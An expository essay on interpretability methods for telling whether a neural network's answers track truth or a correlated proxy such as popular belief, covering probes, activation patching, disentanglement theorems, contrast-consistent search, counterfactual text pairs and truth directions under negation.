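# Telling a Fact from Its Correlated Cue by Intervening Inside a Neural Network

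## Why ordinary inputs cannot tell a fact from a cue that always accompanies it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A good fit does not show what the outputs depend on. A network that sorts true statements from false ones may respond to truth, or to something that accompanies truth in the examples, such as how widely people believe the statement. If the two always occur together in the inputs, the network can get the same score by responding to either one. To tell these possibilities apart, some researchers rewrite the inputs, while others intervene inside the network by changing part of its internal state partway through a computation and observing what happens to the output.

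### Two filled cells and two empty ones

Call the variable that the answer should depend on the *fact*, T. A *proxy*, P, is another variable that agrees with the fact on ordinary inputs. Suppose that T records whether a statement is true and P records whether most people believe it. A quiz about well-known capitals then looks like this:

| | P = 1 (most people believe it) | P = 0 (most people do not) |
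|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (true) | "Paris is the capital of France" | no examples |
| T = 0 (false) | no examples | "Rome is the capital of France" |

Here T and P agree on every available input, a pattern called *perfect co-occurrence*. The empty cells would hold *conflict cases*, in which T and P differ, such as a popular myth or a truth that hardly anyone accepts.

A rule for answering "yes" or "no" from T and P needs an output in each of the four cells. Full marks on the quiz fix the outputs in the two filled cells and leave the other two free, so exactly four rules survive:

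| Rule | T = 1, P = 1 | T = 0, P = 0 | T = 1, P = 0 | T = 0, P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer T | yes | no | yes | no |
| answer P | yes | no | no | yes |
| answer T and P | yes | no | no | no |
| answer T or P | yes | no | yes | yes |

All four rules score 100%. A longer quiz does not help, because the rules agree on every new question. In Bayesian terms, the data are equally probable under each rule, so they leave the odds between the rules unchanged. If a network learns one of them rather than another, that is because of its architecture, its training procedure, or how easily it can compute T and P, and the score doesn't measure any of these. A wrong rule is easier to detect when T and P occasionally conflict. If they conflict in 1% of cases, "answer P" scores 99%, and its failure is clear when those cases are scored separately, though it hardly changes the overall score.

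### What it would mean for an answer to track the truth

The quiz fails to test a property that philosophers call *sensitivity*. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if the belief tracks the truth. *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington, 2020) sets out the four conditions: the proposition is true; the person believes it; if it were not true, the person would not believe it; and if it were true, the person would. Sensitivity is the third condition. A traveller who sees a mirage and believes that there is water ahead fails it even if water happens to be there, since the mirage would have produced the same belief over dry sand. A network meets the matching condition if it would have answered "no" had the statement been false.

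That condition is ambiguous. Barrington discusses someone who sees lightning and expects thunder. Suppose no thunder were coming. If that were because there was no lightning, the person would not expect thunder, so the expectation looks sensitive. If lightning struck but for some reason made no thunder, the person would still expect it. A network that follows "answer P" behaves the same way. If the statement becomes false and popular belief changes with it, the network's answer changes as it should. If the statement becomes false but popular belief does not change, neither does the answer. Only the second case, which holds the proxy fixed, distinguishes the rules.

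The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes a case from Saul Kripke that raises the same problem. A driver is in a county full of fake barn fronts, where every fake is green and every real barn is red, but doesn't know that colour signifies anything. The driver's belief "that is a red barn" passes the sensitivity test, because a fake in the same spot would have been green. Yet intuitively it falls short of knowledge, just as "that is a barn" does. The test fails to exclude the belief because colour correlates perfectly with whether a barn is real.

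Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge, mainly because it allows someone to know that they have hands without knowing that they are not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. This objection concerns what counts as knowledge, so it doesn't affect a test of what an answer depends on. Barrington observes that Nozick's conditions closely match David Lewis's account of causal dependence. Whether an answer tracks the truth is therefore a causal question, best tested by changing something.

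### Reading a network and changing it

A network computes in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, at each position in the input (for a language model, roughly each word). A toy hidden state might be (0.2, −1.3, 0.7); real ones have hundreds or thousands of entries. A *direction* is a line through the space of such lists, and a state's place along it is a weighted sum of the state's entries. With weights 2, 0 and −1, the toy state is at 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. Several directions together span a *subspace*.

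A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some variable from a network's hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that classifies texts by sentiment and a probe that predicts parts of speech from that network's hidden states. Training the probe doesn't change the network's weights, and the probe isn't trained on the sentiment task.

A common score for a probe is the *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair backwards.

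When a fact and a cue always occur together, a probe cannot distinguish them any more than a quiz score can. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this "perfect aliasing" and studies it in a game where a language model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are the same label, so training a probe for either one is the same optimisation and yields the same weights. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so a probe with AUROC *a* for the truth has AUROC 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer. A good detector of the prescribed answer would therefore have a truth AUROC near zero on rival trials, which may look as if the truth has vanished from the network.

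Even when the test data include all four combinations of truth (T) and proxy (P), AUROC can miss a score's dependence on the proxy. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compares a score equal to T with a score equal to T + αP, where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the second score is 1.5 or 1 for true statements and 0.5 or 0 for false ones. Every true statement outranks every false one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. The same holds on the conflict cases alone, where T and P disagree. The difference appears only when P changes while T stays fixed, which leaves the first score unchanged and moves the second by 0.5. Klein found the same pattern in real probes that separate surgeons' biographies from nurses'. After training on data that tied occupation closely to gender, 65 probes on one language model were statistically equivalent to the best in AUROC, but rewriting only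 the subject's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses.

Holding one variable fixed and setting another is an *intervention*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a small circuit. One gate outputs 1 if the first two of four inputs agree, another outputs 1 if the last two agree, and a final gate outputs 1 if those two results agree. On the input 0, 0, 0, 0, both early gates output 1, and so does the final gate. If the second early gate is forced to 0 regardless of its inputs, the final output becomes 0. An *interchange intervention*, which many researchers call activation patching, takes the forced value from another run. On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, the second early gate outputs 0, and copying that 0 into the first run has the same effect. In a large network, a copied value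 has an advantage over an invented one because the network does at least produce it on some actual input.

### Readable, used, and the right variable

People often confuse three questions about a hidden state: whether a variable can be read from it, whether the network uses that variable, and whether the variable is the fact or its proxy. A good probe score is direct evidence only on the first question, and there is plenty of evidence that the three can have different answers.

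Belinkov reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. Harding proposed in 2023 that a system containing information about a variable represents that variable in performing a task only if it uses the information to perform the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria.

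Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts black shapes in an image, measuring both what probes could read from its hidden states and what the network used. The network answered 2 for a picture of a square and a rectangle, and 1 when the rectangle was removed. In the middle layers, the researchers copied the hidden state at the *square* from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although the square looks identical in both pictures. The state at that position therefore carried information about the total, yet probes there recovered the count only weakly. In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' positions with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping those states did not change the answer.

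So how easily a state can be read is not a reliable guide to whether it affects the model's output. The mismatch is smaller for truth probes, but still large. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Google's language model Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with a truth probe, then by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The tops of the two lists shared only 11 to 14% of their features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for 16 random features.

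None of this yet shows whether the variable represents the fact or a cue that accompanies it. Removing the rectangle from Huang and Chang's picture lowers the count by one and also removes three squares' worth of black, so a state copied between the runs with and without the rectangle could carry either the count or the amount of black. Probes have the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a probe for parts of speech may succeed by detecting how common a word is, because word frequency correlates with part of speech.

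In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished a model's supposed reasoning modes with 100% accuracy. The researchers then subtracted from the hidden states whatever they could predict from the source of the question, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to chance, which makes format a plausible alternative explanation. But if each reasoning mode came from its own source, subtracting what the source predicts would also remove the mode, and accuracy would fall whether the probe had learned the format or the mode.

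### Cues that a good reasoner should ignore, and cues it needs

A network often should not disregard the proxy, and *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) explains why. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name in a film review leaves the sentiment unchanged, so the name is irrelevant, even if famous directors receive more praise. The word "not" is different. Suppose a text reporting that the differential compounds to a large sum is paired with the sentence "The differential will not grow". "Not" correlates with the label "contradiction", and a model that outputs "contradiction" whenever the word appears is taking a shortcut, but nobody can label this pair correctly without reading the word.

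Joshi and colleagues distinguish the cases with two probabilities, using definitions adapted from earlier work on causation. Here *x* is the value of a feature and *y* is the label.

- The *probability of necessity* applies to examples that have *x* and *y*. It is the chance that the label would stop being *y* if the feature took a different value.
- The *probability of sufficiency* applies to examples that have neither. It is the chance that the label would become *y* if the feature were set to *x*.

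The director's name is low on both. "Not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency.

The right experiment depends on whether the cue is irrelevant or necessary to the correct answer. If it is irrelevant, an experimenter can change the cue and check that the answer stays the same. If it is necessary, a competent reader would also change their answer when the cue changed, so a changed answer doesn't reveal a fault. The useful test in that case keeps the cue and changes the context so that the correct label differs, but the new material may cause errors of its own. Joshi and colleagues saw how much this can matter when they tested a language model, RoBERTa-large, on sentence pairs that share nearly all their words although one does not follow from the other. The model got 93.6% right on pairs from the ordinary evaluation data and 56.2% on pairs from a purpose-built challenge set, so the two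 sets suggest very different degrees of reliance on word overlap.

One cannot tell from correlation which kind of cue one has. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with an artificial grammar for restaurant reviews. The grammar produces praise for pizza and complaints about sushi with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and the opposite pairings with probability (1 − α)/4 each. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is then (1 + α)/2, or 90% when α is 0.8. At α = 1 the opposite pairings never occur, and the table again has two empty cells. Yet the food has no effect on the sentiment at any α, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a positive review leaves the review positive.

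In the same grammar, sentiment can also depend on a word without correlating with it. Suppose four kinds of sentence are equally common: "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", which are negative. Half the sentences with "wasn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious". Neither word on its own correlates with the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it. Correlation between a feature and a label is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the label to change when we intervene on the feature. Eisenstein concludes that calling a correlation spurious always takes some knowledge of the task beyond the counts in a dataset.

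### Two ways into the empty cells

A researcher can create a conflict case by changing the input, for example by adding popular myths and unpopular truths to the quiz and checking whether the network's answers follow truth or popularity. This requires no access to the network's interior, but such inputs must exist, and rewriting a sentence usually changes more than the researcher intended.

The other way is to change the hidden state. While the network processes "Paris is the capital of France", the researcher replaces the part of the state that carries T with its value from a run on a false statement, and leaves the part that carries P unchanged. The rest of the computation then runs with T = 0 and P = 1, a combination that no question in the quiz contained. Finding the right part to replace is hard. If the false statement also comes from the quiz, most people disbelieve it, so replacing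 slightly too much of the state changes P along with T.

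## What theory says can be separated, and under which assumptions

### A network with two numbers

A two-number example shows what replacing part of a hidden state can achieve. Let T be +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let P be +1 if most people believe it and −1 otherwise. Suppose the hidden state is (3T, P) and the output is the sum of the two numbers, with a positive sum meaning "yes" and a negative sum meaning "no".

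Since T and P agree throughout the quiz, the quiz produces only two states, (3, 1) with output 4 and (−3, −1) with output −4. A probe with weights *a* and *b* scores the first state 3*a* + *b* and the second −(3*a* + *b*), so it classifies every quiz statement correctly whenever 3*a* + *b* is positive. This is true of the weights (1, 0), which read only T, the weights (0, 1), which read only P, and even the weights (1, −2), which count popularity against a statement. Half of all directions meet this condition, and we can't use the quiz to choose among them.

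Swaps are more informative. Start from (3, 1), the state for "Paris is the capital of France", and replace parts of it with their values from the run on "Rome is the capital of France":

| Part replaced | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| first number | (−3, 1) | −2 |
| second number | (3, −1) | 2 |
| both numbers | (−3, −1) | −4 |
| the part along the diagonal (1, 1) | (−1, −3) | −4 |

An intervention can set T and P independently even when the inputs cannot. The first two rows contain the states that a popular myth and an unpopular truth would produce, although the quiz includes neither. Changing T reverses the answer, while changing P only halves the output. The network therefore follows the rule "answer T", which no quiz score could have revealed.

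In the last row, a swap along the diagonal replaces the sum of the two numbers and keeps their difference. The sum goes from 4 to −4 and the difference stays at 2, which gives (−1, −3). This swap produces the same output as replacing the whole state, and a swap along a direction between (1, 1) and (3, 1) would push the output slightly further, to about −4.5. But the first number is always 3 or −3 in a real run, so no combination of T and P produces the state (−1, −3). The swap has mixed the two variables, which cannot be detected from the output alone.

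### Which number is the fact

In the example, we assumed that the first number carries T. Consider a second network whose hidden state is (3P, T). On the quiz, it goes through the same two states as the first network, and every swap in the table gives the same result, even though the second network answers by popularity.

A conflict case distinguishes the two networks. Given a popular myth, where T = −1 and P = +1, the first network computes −3 + 1 = −2 and answers "no", while the second computes 3 − 1 = 2 and answers "yes". The alternative is to find out what determines each internal number. Geiger and colleagues describe an internal variable's content as depending on both its causes and its effects, but swaps between quiz runs test only the effects.

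Both of these networks keep two variables, but training need not produce two. A network can get full marks on the quiz with a single number that is 4 for well-known truths and −4 for well-known falsehoods. If later layers receive only that number, no intervention on it can change T and leave P alone. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a set of pictures in which taller people have longer feet. A system that learns from them may encode height and foot length as one "size". A researcher can still test such a network with rewritten inputs, and an earlier layer may hold the two variables separately.

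Even when a network keeps T and P separate, a description of its state can hide this. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses a small example that fits the quiz. If T and P are again 1 or 0, we can describe the state by P and a new variable D, which is 1 when T and P disagree and 0 when they agree. This description loses no information, because D and P together determine T. But setting T to 0 now means setting D to the current value of P, rather than setting one variable to a fixed value. D is also always 0 on the quiz, so it would look like a constant that nobody needs to study.

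Zaghw and colleagues prove which redescriptions are safe for every causal model that assigns each concept its own block of numbers. The coordinates within a block can be changed in any reversible way, and the numbers can be reordered as long as one keeps track of which concept each belongs to. Any other reversible change is unsafe for at least one such model, though it may be safe for a particular one. A swap therefore depends on where the boundary between T and P lies, but not on the coordinates used inside T's block.

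### Finding the boundary from data alone

Research on *disentanglement* tries to learn such boundaries automatically. It aims for a representation in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor, such as the size of an object in a picture or the angle of view. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that learning such a representation from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the data and the learning method.

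The reason is easiest to see with two independent factors, *z*₁ and *z*₂, that follow the same bell curve centred on zero. The variables (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 are also independent and follow that same bell curve, but changing either original factor changes both of them. A process that starts from the new pair, converts it back to the original pair and then draws the picture produces exactly the same distribution of pictures. A representation that separates the original pair must mix the new pair, and the pictures give no basis for preferring either pair. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixed alternatives exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this result holds even with infinite data.

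The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so methods could still succeed in practice, since real pictures may have some structure that happens to suit a method. To see whether current methods did succeed, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. They found no way to pick out the good models without the true factor labels, and the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

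Their theorem also assumes that the factors are independent, which is an easier case than the quiz. Träuble and colleagues found that the problem gets worse when factors are correlated. The models in question assume that their internal coordinates are independent, so a model with one coordinate for height and another for foot length would give too much probability to pictures of short people with very long feet, which hardly ever occur. Under certain smoothness conditions, the researchers prove that such a model can match the data exactly only if it mixes the factors. The mixed description therefore fits correlated data better than the separate one does, while the two fit equally well when the factors are independent.

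In one experiment on synthetic images of 3D shapes, they correlated object size with viewing angle and scored how hard the two were to separate in the models' coordinates. The score rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation they tried, where higher means harder to separate. One model trained with the strongest correlation had separated the other factors well, and it could still reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. It had mixed the two factors across two coordinates without merging them into one, so a change of coordinates could in principle recover them.

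Labels made that recovery easy. Given the true size and angle for 100 pictures, a simple linear correction lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 1,000 labelled pictures the score fell to 0.15, and with 10,000 it fell no further. The correction could fail when the factors had no natural order, as with colours, or when other coordinates also carried the correlation.

Pairs of pictures that differed in a single factor also worked, without any labels. The pairs preserved the correlation, so two pictures that differed only in size usually differed very little, yet the models often separated the factors perfectly. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a theory of when such partial information is sufficient, covering labels for some factors, matched pairs and rankings.

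None of this help works when T and P always occur together, because labels for T are then also labels for P, and no two ordinary inputs differ in T but agree in P. The methods of Träuble and colleagues depend on the small disagreements that remain when a correlation is strong but imperfect.

If such disagreements do not occur naturally, someone has to create them by intervening on the factors that generate the data. Several theorems specify how many interventions are needed. A *perfect* intervention cuts a factor off from its usual causes. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* that data from perfect interventions can identify the factors however they depend on each other. According to *Causal Component Analysis* (2023), ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each factor is enough in its setting, and one intervention fewer is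 not. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves a related result for two factors when nobody knows which intervention targeted which factor.

For the quiz, interventions of this kind would mean rewriting the questions rather than swapping parts of a hidden state. Ahuja and colleagues also guarantee recovery of the factors only "up to permutation and scaling". The method separates the factors but does not identify which is which, so someone still has to recognise one of them as truth.

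### Looking for knowledge by its consistency

Truth has logical properties that a random factor lacks, and one might hope to recognise it by those. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method called *contrast-consistent search*. It uses no labels. Each yes-no question becomes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The method takes the model's hidden state for each text and subtracts the average state for texts with that ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves matter less. It then trains a probe that gives the two texts probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, by minimising

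(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe gives one of the two a probability near 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, but its loss would be zero without the second term.

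Across five language models and ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correction for bias towards one answer. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. These results show that unlabelled hidden states contain a good deal of information about correct answers. Burns and colleagues also argued that few other features of a language model would be consistent in the way that truth is.

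*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, so the formula does not single out truth. Call the property's value *h*, either 1 or 0, and let the probe give *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero. The property could be whether the correct answer is "yes", whether most people think it is, or the result of a coin toss for each question. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. It shows that, under a slightly corrected version of the formula, for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, another probe sorts them that way with the same loss.

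These theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a simple probe could compute those functions from a real hidden state or that training would find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, about the sentiment of film reviews, and added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of them sorted the prompts by the added word with 100% accuracy.

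Another experiment is closer to the problem of truth and popular belief. In the prompt, the researchers described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and no longer predicted the actual sentiment. But Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same score by detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text. Her opinion and this match always occur together in the experiment, so the result shows that the probe found a proxy but not which one.

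Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so one could list them and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many different groups helps a model predict internet text, and each group's beliefs may be as consistent as the truth.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested for uniqueness by training a series of probes, each at right angles to the earlier ones. The first 20 probes had similar accuracy. In UnifiedQA, ruling out the first probe's direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Roger also removed a single direction, the difference between the average states for true and false texts, and accuracy dropped to about 50%. There may still have been more than one variable, because the two-number network behaves in the same way. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1)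 are at right angles and both are perfect probes, but removing the direction (3, 1), which separates the two averages, turns both quiz states into (0, 0), so one direction can hold everything that a probe could read from the quiz and still combine two variables.

Commenting on Roger's results, Burns wrote that the 20 directions might be equivalent in practice if they sort texts into roughly the same two groups. That is reasonable for texts like those tested, but not for conflict cases, where two directions that sort every ordinary input the same way can give opposite answers.

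### When any network matches any algorithm

Swaps test what the network uses, which avoids one weakness of consistency-based search, but they have a similar weakness in the choice of which part to swap. In the two-number network, the right parts were the numbers themselves. In a real network, researchers usually have to redescribe the hidden state first. They apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns the state into new coordinates, then swap some of these coordinates between runs, convert the result back and let the network finish. A hypothesis such as "compute T and P separately, then answer T" predicts the output after each swap, and the share of correct predictions is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the map to make these predictions correct.

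Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs lead to different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output follows from at least one hidden state.
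- The steps of the algorithm fit into the network in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, each hidden state identifies the input that produced it, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. For any pair of runs, it can map the swapped coordinates to a hidden state that produces the output the algorithm would give after the swap. The third condition guarantees that such a state exists.

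A network that ignores truth and answers by popularity still solves the quiz. So does a network whose later layers use only a merged variable. If either network meets the other conditions, there is a map under which it appears to compute T and P separately and answer T, even though it makes no such separation.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find maps of this kind. In their main language task, a text mentions two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They tested Pythia language models and used small reversible neural networks as the maps. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem does not cover these models because they do not meet its last condition.

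One reply is to allow only linear maps, which replace each number with a weighted sum of the originals. Such maps cannot implement the lookup table, and the theorem does not apply to them. They also gave much more sensible results in the experiment. With the largest model (410 million parameters), their accuracy rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's own performance, and came close to perfect only at the end.

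But the conclusion then depends on the restriction to linear maps. "This network computes T separately from P" becomes "if the network stores its variables linearly, it computes T separately from P". The assumption has some support. A later layer can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract, and Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model uses and stores non-linearly. But they also cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues find the rising accuracy of linear maps suggestive, but say they cannot formally justify this intuition. They advise researchers to use linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise to accept some trade-off between a map's complexity and its accuracy.

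Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a map by what it predicts. They accept that even a contrived map gives control over the network, and they are willing to call this implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such map explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also hold for inputs not used to find the map. The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest that this test can rule out some maps. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A test on new inputs can expose a lookup table, but it cannot show whether a variable represents truth or popularity if the two also agree on those inputs.

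*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also make an intervention misleading. Suppose that a hidden state contains G, which is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and N, which makes the verb singular when positive and plural when negative. Nothing later in the network uses G. The sentences "The man … is" and "The woman … is" have the states (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The reversible linear map (G, 2G + N) turns these into (−1, −1) and (1, 3). Copying the first coordinate from the woman's state into the man's gives (1, −1), and converting back gives G = 1 and N = −3, so the verb becomes plural. The swap makes gender appear to control the verb's number, although the map created the only link between them.

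The theorem gives conditions under which such a map must exist. One direction must separate the inputs by some feature, another must steer the output, and the groups of states must be compact enough along the first direction relative to their distance from the point where the output changes. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers rotations, the narrower class of linear maps that DAS normally uses.

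In the language model Pythia-1B, researchers found a map that made the subject's gender control whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb, though English has no such rule. They then tested a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping a learned coordinate changed the tens digit as a carry should, so removing the carry from 27 + 64 should turn 91 into 81. But after they deleted the two dimensions found with the map, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model adds without using those dimensions, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

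## Rewriting the text so that truth and its usual companions disagree

### Two texts with one difference

A *counterfactual pair* is two texts that differ in only one variable. Changing only the fact or only the proxy in an ordinary text produces a conflict case.

Such pairs were first used in language research largely as training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik and colleagues studied a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence alone often reveals the answer, and a network that saw only second sentences got 69% right, when guessing would get about a third. The researchers had people rewrite either the first or the second sentence so that the correct label changed while the other sentence stayed the same.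 After retraining on the original and rewritten pairs together, the network that saw only second sentences got 44% right.

Training mostly on rewritten pairs improved accuracy on rewritten test pairs more than adding ordinary data did. With 8,300 ordinary training pairs, a classifier that read both sentences scored 77.8% on ordinary test pairs and 55.4% on rewritten ones. With the same number of training pairs, most of them rewritten, it scored 73.5% on ordinary test pairs and 67.1% on rewritten ones. With 500,000 ordinary training pairs, it scored 90.4% and 64.3%.

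Gardner and colleagues turned the method into a test in 2020. Experts on a dataset make small edits to its test examples, usually so that the correct label changes, and the edited examples form a *contrast set*. CEBaB, a 2022 collection of restaurant reviews, applied the idea to several variables. People rewrote real reviews to change the opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance while keeping the rest, and other people rated the sentiment of the rewritten reviews.

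A classifier trained on pairs of original and edited texts also learns that whatever the edit left unchanged doesn't matter. Suppose a positive film review praises both the acting and the plot, and an editor makes it negative by rewriting only the remark about the acting. Both versions praise the plot but have opposite labels, so praise for the plot looks irrelevant. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), Joshi and He describe each edit as a vector added to the text's features. The ideal vector changes every feature that determines the label and no others. Real editors often rely on simple patterns and change only a few of these features, so a classifier trained on their edits can give too little weight to the rest.

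### Adding "not" sets truth against likelihood

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out that truth in natural text correlates with style, topic and phrase frequency. One of the most troublesome correlates is *likelihood*, the probability that a language model gives to a text. A model that has learned geography gives "The city of Paris is in France" a higher probability than "The city of Paris is in Japan", so researchers can easily mistake a likelihood probe for a truth probe.

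Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured the correlation between the truth of statements and the log probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B assigns them. It was 0.85 for simple statements about where cities are and 0.95 for statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they inserted "not" into the statements, the correlations became −0.63 and −0.89. This happened because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability, although it makes the sentence false.

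A probe that responds only to likelihood should therefore do well on plain statements and worse than chance on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark trained such a probe on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) or the 100th most likely, according to a smaller model. The probe was accurate on the Spanish words but did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where truth and likelihood conflict.

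Probes trained on city statements and their negations did better than probes trained on the plain statements alone, largely because they improved on negated statements about Spanish words. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about whether a statement is true, beyond how likely its text is.

Adding "not" to a statement reverses truth and popular belief together. Most people accept that Paris is in France and reject the claim that it is not. Like the quiz, the negated statements therefore include no true statements that most people reject and no false statements that most people accept. This means they cannot show whether the probes distinguish truth from popular belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot separate truth from being "commonly believed".

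### Why a probe can run backwards on negated statements

Researchers had already noticed that truth probes trained on affirmative statements, those without a "not", often failed on negated ones. To explain this, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed in *Truth is Universal* that the hidden state varies with T along one direction, *t*_G, and with T × *q* along another, *t*_P. Here T is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *q* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In affirmative statements *q* is always +1, so T and T × *q* are always equal.

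A toy state with the two numbers (T, 2T*q*) shows what goes wrong:

| Statement | State | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

On the first two rows, the average true state minus the average false state is (2, 4), which gives a probe with weights in the ratio 1 to 2. This probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. The second number, a proxy for truth, is positive whenever the sentence pairs Paris with its actual country, even if it contains "not".

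We can separate the two directions by including negated statements. The same subtraction on the last two rows gives (2, −4). Adding the two differences gives (4, 0), which points along *t*_G, and subtracting them gives (0, 8), which points along *t*_P. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) applied this method to the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated ones.

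Including negated statements is not always enough, since the method must also use them. Vicidomini took differences between true and false statements, mixed affirmative and negated pairs without labeling which were which, and extracted the direction of greatest variation. That direction was almost the same as *t*_P, the direction that reverses under negation, with a cosine of 0.959 (1 would mean the same direction). Its cosine with *t*_G was only 0.157.

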